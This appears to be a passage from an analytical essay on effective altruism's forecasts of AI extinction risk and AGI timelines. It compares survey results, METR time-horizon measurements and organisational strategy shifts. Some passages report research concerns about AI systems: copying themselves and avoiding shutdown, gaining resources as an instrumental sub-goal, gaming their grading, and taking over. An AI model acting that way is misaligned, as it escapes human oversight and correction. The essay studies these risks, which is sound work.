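Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. They read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics had also read Karnofsky's essays on why this century might be the most important in history before the project. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the disagreement.

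Nearly all of the small change in estimates came from the concerned group, where six people lowered theirs and nobody raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected after GPT-4 came out, not because of the sceptics. One person had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which lowered their estimate without making them more optimistic about the future.

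The concerned group's estimates may be more useful for judging the description of EA than the gap between the groups. The researchers had looked for people who could make the case for worry, many of them recommended by the largest EA funder. By the end, the group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe before 2100 was 20%, and its highest was 55%. The study could have found the 167-fold difference between the two groups' medians even if nobody in it expected catastrophe soon.

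Both groups expected powerful AI, which the researchers defined as AI that beats people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

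Those dates reflected four disagreements. The groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people in every area, and on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. Sceptics thought that killing every human would be hard even for a very advanced AI, since many people live in remote places. They were also more confident that society would respond to warning signs in time.

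When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was about ten times their figure for extinction, but the gap between the groups was still very large, so the difficulty of killing everyone was not the main source of the disagreement.

Some of the difference seems to come from broader outlooks, not just views about AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to follow arguments with many theoretical steps, which sceptics distrusted. Both starting points are defensible, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show which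 one suits a technology without precedent.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' median from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Without one by 2030, the concerned group's estimates would fall slightly. Weighting each outcome by its likelihood, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 1.2 points on average.

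Another informative crux for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect their peers to react to new evidence, though deference could also contribute.

The two groups disagreed less about the longer term. Both were asked about a wider set of bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human wellbeing. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics also objected to that label. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying should lead to the same policy.

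The median attendee at the Summit on Existential Security gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100, while the tournament's experts in 2022 gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause. The difference in definition could account for the whole gap between these figures. In the online discussion of the study, one commenter who mostly agreed with the concerned group objected to the study's focus on extinction, which they thought perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some sort. Dividing the Summit's 25% by five gives 5%, close to the experts' 6%. That would still be about five times the superforecasters' median of 1%.

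### When outsiders expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it does, a date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a date of 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

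Those dates make AGI look closer than it should, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would think that, if AGI does arrive this century, it has a 25% chance of existing by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives at all this century gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%.

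The median date at the Summit, two months earlier, was 2033. The two surveys asked about rather different things, so the 17-year gap between their dates is not a good measure of how much sooner EA's leaders on existential risk expect AGI than outside experts do.

| | Summit | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | Every occupation that is mainly non-physical |
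| Standard | Better than people | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks |
| Cost | Cheaper than people | Up to five times the cost of people |
| Availability | Possible to build | On sale |
| Who decides that AGI exists | The respondent | More than half of the panel |
| Chance that AGI never arrives | Included | Set aside |

Some of these differences push the panel's date later than the Summit's. Beating a top professional in every desk job is harder than beating an ordinary one in most of them, and a product goes on sale only after it has been shown to be feasible. Panellists also had to guess when their colleagues would agree. An economist who expects AGI in 2038 might expect half the panel to still dispute its arrival in 2045. Other differences push the panel's date earlier. Its definition excludes physical work and allows a much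 higher cost, and its dates are conditional on AGI arriving.

A footnote to the panel's results defines AGI as the first commercial system to outperform the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Outperforming the best humans is harder than reaching the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks could be easier than performing strongly in every occupation. Readers can't tell how much of the spread in dates comes from panellists using different thresholds.

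Even so, part of the gap is probably real. Leaving out physical work would make the Summit's date earlier, perhaps by the one to three years one attendee suggested. Removing the panel's conditional wording would make its date about seven years later. For the two groups to hold the same view, the panel's tougher standard and the wait for colleagues to agree would have to add about 25 years. That seems like a lot, although nobody has asked both groups the same question.

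Outsiders' expectations have been rising. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that runs from minor inventions to the emergence of humans. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts. The superforecasters started lower, and the two groups are now almost level.

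Many of the panel's members expected AGI within a few decades, but the panel was still fairly optimistic about AI. When asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. These answers don't measure p(doom), because someone could expect a positive effect and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

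### What AI researchers say

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by much more than 17 years. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

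AI researchers' forecast for when machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than their forecast for every task, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people picture priests, nannies and judges when asked about occupations, but something they could test in a laboratory when asked about tasks. Depending on which forecast they used, a journalist could have reported in good faith that AI researchers expected full automation in their own lifetimes or that they expected it in the next century.

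The survey's questions about danger had a similar problem. The median answer was a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only one way this could happen, so its answer should have been lower. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

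These results are dated, since the field has changed a great deal in three years, but people still cite them to show that worry about AI extends well beyond EA. Critics objected that AI Impacts had received money from EA funders and that about 85% of the researchers it invited never answered. The funding objection is hard to quantify. A funder can influence which questions get asked, but Open Philanthropy also paid for the 11-against-11 study, which published the sceptics' 0.12% as prominently as the concerned group's 20%.

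The possible effect of non-response is easier to calculate. Half the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. If such people were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, they would make up a third of everyone invited, and if they were four times as likely, a fifth. AI Impacts checked response rates but could not rule this out, because it had no way to compare people by their opinions on AI risk. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger thinks that starting from a defined list of authors, as AI Impacts did, makes it clearer whom the answers represent than the tournament's mixture of applicants and contacts does.

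In a smaller 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their familiarity with arguments about AI risk. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

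Experts outside AI safety may be less worried because they haven't encountered the arguments, and might worry more if they had. Field leans toward this explanation and recommends explaining the basic concepts better. Alternatively, people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary. In that case, teaching skeptics the concepts might not persuade many of them.

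A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between the two readings. The 11-against-11 study somewhat supports the second, because its sceptics learned the arguments in detail and barely changed their minds. But those sceptics had already considered AI risk in the tournament and rejected it. An expert who has never encountered instrumental convergence might react differently. Researchers could test this by teaching the concept to a random half of a group and asking everyone for a p(doom) a month later.

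### Percentages and odds

Every figure so far depends on people being able to express a small probability as a number, and the tournament's own data suggest that many can't. The organisers also asked members of the public for estimates in percentages, and the median answers were 2% for AI causing human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. They then asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and provided a list of unlikely events for comparison, such as being killed by lightning. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

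For AI, the public's estimate drops by a factor of 600,000 when people give odds instead of a percentage. The percentage version puts the public close to the AI experts, while the odds version puts it far below the superforecasters. Multiplying each probability by eight billion lives, as in Ingrid's calculation, gives 160 million expected deaths for the percentage version and about 270 for the odds version.

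It isn't clear which answer is closer to what people believe. When asked for a percentage, people may give the kind of number they see in daily life, such as the chance of rain, and so say 2% when they mean "very unlikely". Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. But showing people a list of unlikely events could make their answers too low. When the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, perhaps because they wanted to give the lowest answer available, whatever it was.

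Comparisons can also improve a guess. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000. The true figure is around one in 50,000. There are records of deaths from stings but none of human extinction, so it is hard to know whether comparisons also improve guesses about extinction.

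Members of the public gave much lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. Commenters on the tournament argued about how far this applied to experts and superforecasters, whom the organisers had asked only for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both much less than the drop among the public, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about one in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about one in 330,000. The experts would then be the less worried group.

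Another commenter suspected that the examples had affected the answers more than the switch to odds had, and offered to bet on it. The organisers had changed both at once, so their data can't separate the two effects. The commenter proposed an experiment to do so, in which one group would see percentages alongside very unlikely events and another would see odds alongside fairly common ones. The tournament's participants were also given figures for comparison. Their briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which might well have led an expert unsure whether to write 0.5% or 5% to choose 5%.

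These effects make it risky to say that insiders are eight times, or 167 times, as worried as outsiders, because much of the ratio depends on how people translate "unlikely" into a number. The effects should matter less for belief in short-timeline doom, which requires thinking that catastrophe is more likely than not. Someone who means one in a million might say 2% but almost certainly wouldn't say 60%. Most research on forecasting also concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%, where people have more practice and some have been shown to forecast well.

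## Checking the forecasting record

Self-selection could fill AI safety with people who expect an AI catastrophe, either because they noticed a real risk early or because they are easily alarmed. Old forecasts can help distinguish these explanations, because whether a forecast came true doesn't depend on who made it or why they joined the field.

Checking the forecasting record works for predictions about what AI can do, but hardly at all for predictions of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction by 2030 a 0.02% chance and the median superforecaster gave it almost no chance. Nobody would be left to check the forecasts after an extinction, and survival to 2031 would shift the odds in favor of the superforecasters' estimate by only about one part in 5,000.

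### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute checked how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes, including those on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
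| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, a reader who started out undecided could multiply those ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts understood AI progress better. But the results are not independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. In the extreme case, the four results count as a single piece of evidence, and the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

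The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. If the experts tended to expect fast change, that would have made their forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate ones.

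Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions favored the formulas, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

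The institute then sorted participants into four groups by forecasting accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100, to see whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results don't favour higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The accuracy score combined questions on topics as different as hydrogen prices and maths tests, which makes it a weak guide to anyone's judgement about AI. A better-targeted set of questions might still find a link.

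The next large batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030. In one of them, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### Forecasts of task length

Many recent forecasts use a measure that METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on short tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so confusing the two leads to an error of more than a factor of five.

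In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase predicted for the year had therefore happened with nearly eight months left.

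The panel had in effect assumed a doubling time of about seven months, since growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December is a little over one doubling. METR's recent trend was a doubling every four months, which would have given more than six hours by December. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Starting from the May figure, the horizon would reach eight hours by about February 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

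People who expected fast progress overestimated it in 2025. That spring, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies fully automate AI research in 2027 and AI's abilities then grow explosively. A curve on one of its graphs reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter pointed out on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The best measured figure was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario needed models to score 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain.

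Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. He acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this hadn't happened. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 days, but not hugely.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast too low and then perhaps too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues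 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best horizon would reach around 35 hours by the end of the year, within Cotra's original range.

| Forecast | Success rate | For | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, as a plausible fast case | 50% | August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
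| "AI 2027", one curve | 80% | End of 2025 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours (April 2026) |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% | End of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours (November, new tasks) |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours (November, new tasks) |
| Median expert on the panel, spring 2026 | 80% | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May) |

The November figures are an imperfect test of Cotra's forecasts because they come from a new and harder set of tasks. METR had already warned that its old tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. The November figures also can't settle the panel's forecast, which was for the 80% horizon, because they measure the 50% horizon. If the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours, well above the panel's median, but that is only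 a guess.

Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

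Doublings of an AI model's time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who treat every doubling as an equal step may misjudge how much a model has improved.

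### How timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, timelines in and around EA became much shorter. OpenAI had just released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Amodei said that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years, which means by early 2027 or early 2028.

By the end of 2025 the mood had reversed, and the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over twelve months (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). Developers had hoped that training models on maths and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make them good at messier jobs such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also concluded that much of the improvement in models came from giving them more computing time per question, which would be too expensive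 to keep increasing.

The "AI 2027" forecasters moved their dates as well. When they published the scenario, they already expected AI to outdo the best human programmers about a year and a half later than it does in the story. They then found that their model had left out how improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Correcting this added another one to two years.

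Yarrow Bouchard, a critic within EA, saw this as a pattern of excuses. In the December essay *How I hope the EA community will respond*, Bouchard (2025) compared it to Elon Musk promising every year that Tesla's cars will drive themselves within a year. Bouchard also cited Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September. When September came, Amodei said this was true within Anthropic, then explained that he meant many of its teams. The criticism was fair, since in mid-2026 Anthropic still put the share of its own code that Claude wrote at 80%.

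Some of Bouchard's own predictions have held up just as badly. In the essay, Bouchard called AI a probable bubble and argued that it could do little of practical or financial value for businesses. According to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026. One member replied to Bouchard that a 10% chance of AI transforming the world this decade was enough to justify EA's work on it. That view doesn't depend on a particular date, so a missed date hardly counts against it.

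Timelines had begun to shorten again as Bouchard was writing. Many programmers who tried Claude Opus 4.5 that December found they could hand it whole projects. Wiblin later called his recorded explanation of why timelines had lengthened possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July he had shortened his own timeline by about a year, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He also withdrew much of the argument about cost after Redwood Research found that AI was completing METR's tasks for around 3% of what a person would charge, with no sign of that share rising.

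The biggest recent shift came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, inferred that using AI made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Each also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

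Their scenario therefore predicted faster progress on task length than occurred in 2025, but by their own estimate, actual AI-driven speed-up in 2026 is five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up is much harder to check because METR's report was heavily redacted. Ramez Naam, a critic of these forecasts, says Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

Changing a forecast can be reasonable. If the dates had always moved later, people could have noticed the pattern and corrected for it in advance. Instead, the dates moved later and then earlier within two years, which looks more like overreaction to the latest model, though some of the news was surprising.

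These changes also make the surveys of EA's leaders out of date. The Summit's attendees answered in February 2026, when views had only begun to shift. If each of them has since moved their AGI date a year earlier, as Wiblin did, and their estimates of the danger haven't changed, the upper limit on short-timeline doom in the group would rise from 22% to about 25%, the most their risk estimates allow.

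### Whether test results carry over to real work

Forecasts based on METR's tasks could accurately predict performance on those tasks and still be wrong about AGI. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has written down.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. Extending METR's trend with a broader index of AI ability gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

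Much of that gap is between METR's measurements and other people's extrapolations from them. The 80% horizon that METR measured in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the rest may come from real tasks that no one could have completed, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. But a fifteenfold difference is large, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

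Other tests had similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An AI manager that has been running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café can't cook. Its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

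Wiblin thinks models are getting better at such messy work, having gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidy tasks is closing or widening. AGI could arrive within a few years if the gap is closing, but if it is widening, AI may become a superb programmer long before it can run a café, and 2027 will be another date that forecasters got wrong. A widening gap would not rule out faster AI research, since nobody knows how many human skills an AI needs before it can improve itself.

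### Forecasts of a takeover

These results all concern when AGI will arrive, but short-timeline doom also depends on how likely AGI is to end in catastrophe. Suppose that after the news of 2026 Ingrid and Tomás both raise their chance of AGI within five years to 90%. Ingrid still thinks there is a 5% chance that it ends in catastrophe, so her overall figure rises from 3% to 4.5%. Tomás still puts that chance at 60%, so his rises from 42% to 54%. They now agree about timelines but disagree as much as before about how likely AGI is to end in catastrophe.

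Faster progress could also affect the second number, because it leaves less time to make AI safe. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. Mowshowitz, who also responded to METR's findings on Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that AI is likely to kill everyone if progress is this fast. These are serious arguments, but METR was measuring how quickly AI improves, and its estimate would be the same whether or not the resulting systems were safe.

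Bouchard tries to test predictions of doom directly by calculating how often predictions of the end of the world have come true, and gets "0.00%". Anyone alive to do that calculation would get the same answer, whatever the real danger had been. The long list of failed prophecies is a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, has made the most prominent current forecast that people will be able to check. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In March he had written that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He had also placed the present at around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, presumably meaning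 that in 2021 he saw about a 90% chance that AI would advance more slowly than it has.

The deadline is November 2029, but "high" is vague and could mean a risk of only 20%. Suppose Christiano meant 40% and a sceptic says 1%. Christiano then gives a 60% chance of no takeover by the deadline, and the sceptic gives 99%. If three years pass without a takeover, a reader who began with equal trust in both should become modestly more confident in the sceptic, moving from 50% to about 62%.

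Some of Christiano's reasoning can be checked sooner. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can measure how often models cheat on tests and whether new training methods reduce it. They would still have to judge how likely a model that cheats on tests is to seize power, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

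## Tracing the belief's effect on organisations

If the leaders of an EA organisation believe AGI is coming soon, that should affect what the organisation does, but growth in its AI work is poor evidence that they hold this belief. An organisation may expand its AI work because funders offer money for it, because more applicants want to do it, or because its staff think, like Ingrid, that a 3% risk is worth working on. 80,000 Hours, for example, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, nine years before it reorganised around AGI.

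Better evidence would be an organisation giving short timelines as its reason for a change, or people who expect AGI at different times making different choices. Neither is conclusive, since stated reasons can be incomplete and people who expect AGI sooner may hold other unusual views that explain their choices.

### The change at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours (2025) announced in March that it would concentrate on helping people work towards a safe transition to a world with AGI. It thought AGI by 2030 was "plausible", much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people could still influence AGI because laws and norms were not yet in place, and it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside its other subjects.

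Timelines were therefore part of the stated reasoning, but "plausible" is much weaker than "likely". The version on 80,000 Hours' own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it dropped the 2030 date in early 2026. By then it thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gave neither period more than a 50% chance.

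On those figures, 80,000 Hours probably didn't have short timelines even when it reorganised around AGI. It also never claimed that AGI would more likely than not end in catastrophe. To decide to reorganise, it only had to believe that AGI might come soon and might go very badly.

The later date did not change the strategy. 80,000 Hours (2026) justified the same focus in May 2026 by predicting that AI would be able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. It chose a cautious date so that the document would not need constant updating, and asked readers not to treat 2040 as its current view. Still, if 2040 is soon enough to justify the strategy, the strategy doesn't depend on AGI arriving within five years.

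80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI and would probably publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It would also do less to build the EA community and set a higher bar for listing jobs in other fields. It kept its old articles online but made them less prominent, and it continued to cover dangers that AI could make worse, such as engineered pandemics.

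In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) described the shift as part of a "larger bet on AI advancing a lot soon". The review also covers several changes that had other causes.

| Change | Stated reason | Did AI timelines play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted headhunting (2023) | A larger network, more jobs to fill, and a higher chance of transformative AI soon | Yes, in part |
| Started a video team (2024) | Earlier videos had done well and audiences were moving from text to video | No |
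| Stopped writing new articles unrelated to AGI (2025) | AGI was plausible by 2030 and staff time was limited | Yes |
| Cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million (2025) | Adverts attracted too few promising users for the cost | No |

The clearest example of timelines changing a decision is 80,000 Hours' return to headhunting. It stopped drawing up lists of candidates for employers in 2021, when early data suggested that career advice was better value. It started again two years later, partly because programmes that work quickly are more attractive if transformative AI may come soon. By mid-2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 people who had found positions at least partly as a result, or about one for every 20 searches.

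Before the 2025 shift, 80,000 Hours had already decided to make more videos, for ordinary reasons to do with its audience. The video team's first long video, which had 5.1 million views by the time of the review, was about the "AI 2027" scenario, but that doesn't prove that belief in short timelines led to the team's creation. Since the shift, the organisation has grown to 50 staff and written two new chapters on AI for its career guide, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026).

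### What members objected to

Many of the objections on the Forum had little to do with when AGI would arrive. One commenter on the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025), who works on AI full-time, was disappointed that a central EA organisation was putting so much into a single cause. The commenter accepted that timelines had shortened, but thought it unclear whether the case for AGI being an existential risk had become stronger or weaker.

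Chana Messinger, who runs the video team, replied that organisations should act on what their staff believe. Messinger accepted that the shift "could definitely be a mistake", either because 80,000 Hours had misjudged the risk or because the shift would put off part of its audience and damage the wider community. Another staff member thought a smaller audience would be worth it, because some careers do far more good than others, and hoped the new message would attract older people who respond to urgency.

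A commenter called Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a new name and keep the old brand for general advice. Rocky argued that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs nuclear and pandemic specialists to do their best work now, whether or not they believe in short timelines. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. But a second site wouldn't have settled how to divide its existing staff between AI and everything else.

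Harnes asked what would happen to people who come to EA through more intuitive causes, such as global health, and only later take an interest in AI. If they leave when the first page they see is about AGI, the shift could eventually leave fewer people working on AI. In *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a new member accepted that the decision might be justified but was wary of how little say the community had in it. The member reported that roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI.

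Another critic thought 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring that it had finished working out how to do the most good. Koehler, who works there, replied that people and organisations have always needed a more concrete goal than "the good". That is true, but it answers the criticism only if the organisation keeps checking whether it has the right goal, which is harder when it no longer researches the alternatives.

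### The Centre for Effective Altruism's bet on growth

The Centre for Effective Altruism saw the same AI progress but chose a different direction. Its board was open to changing course when it was looking for a new chief executive, but Robinson, whom it appointed, committed the Centre to promoting EA's principles instead of any one cause. He wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism", and in the Centre's strategy for 2025 and 2026 he rejected "becoming an AI org". The Centre planned to enlarge the community, improve its reputation and find more donors so that EA relied less on Open Philanthropy, and Robinson did not base any of these aims on a date for AGI.

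The Centre for Effective Altruism seems to be planning as if the movement has some time. Its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that the number of people taking part in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, well above the target of 7.5–10%. For 2026 the Centre aimed for slower growth, of 10–15%, because it wanted to use the year to prepare for much faster growth from 2027 onwards. Someone confident that AGI would arrive in 2027 would probably not plan this way, since many of the new members would join too late to do much before it came.

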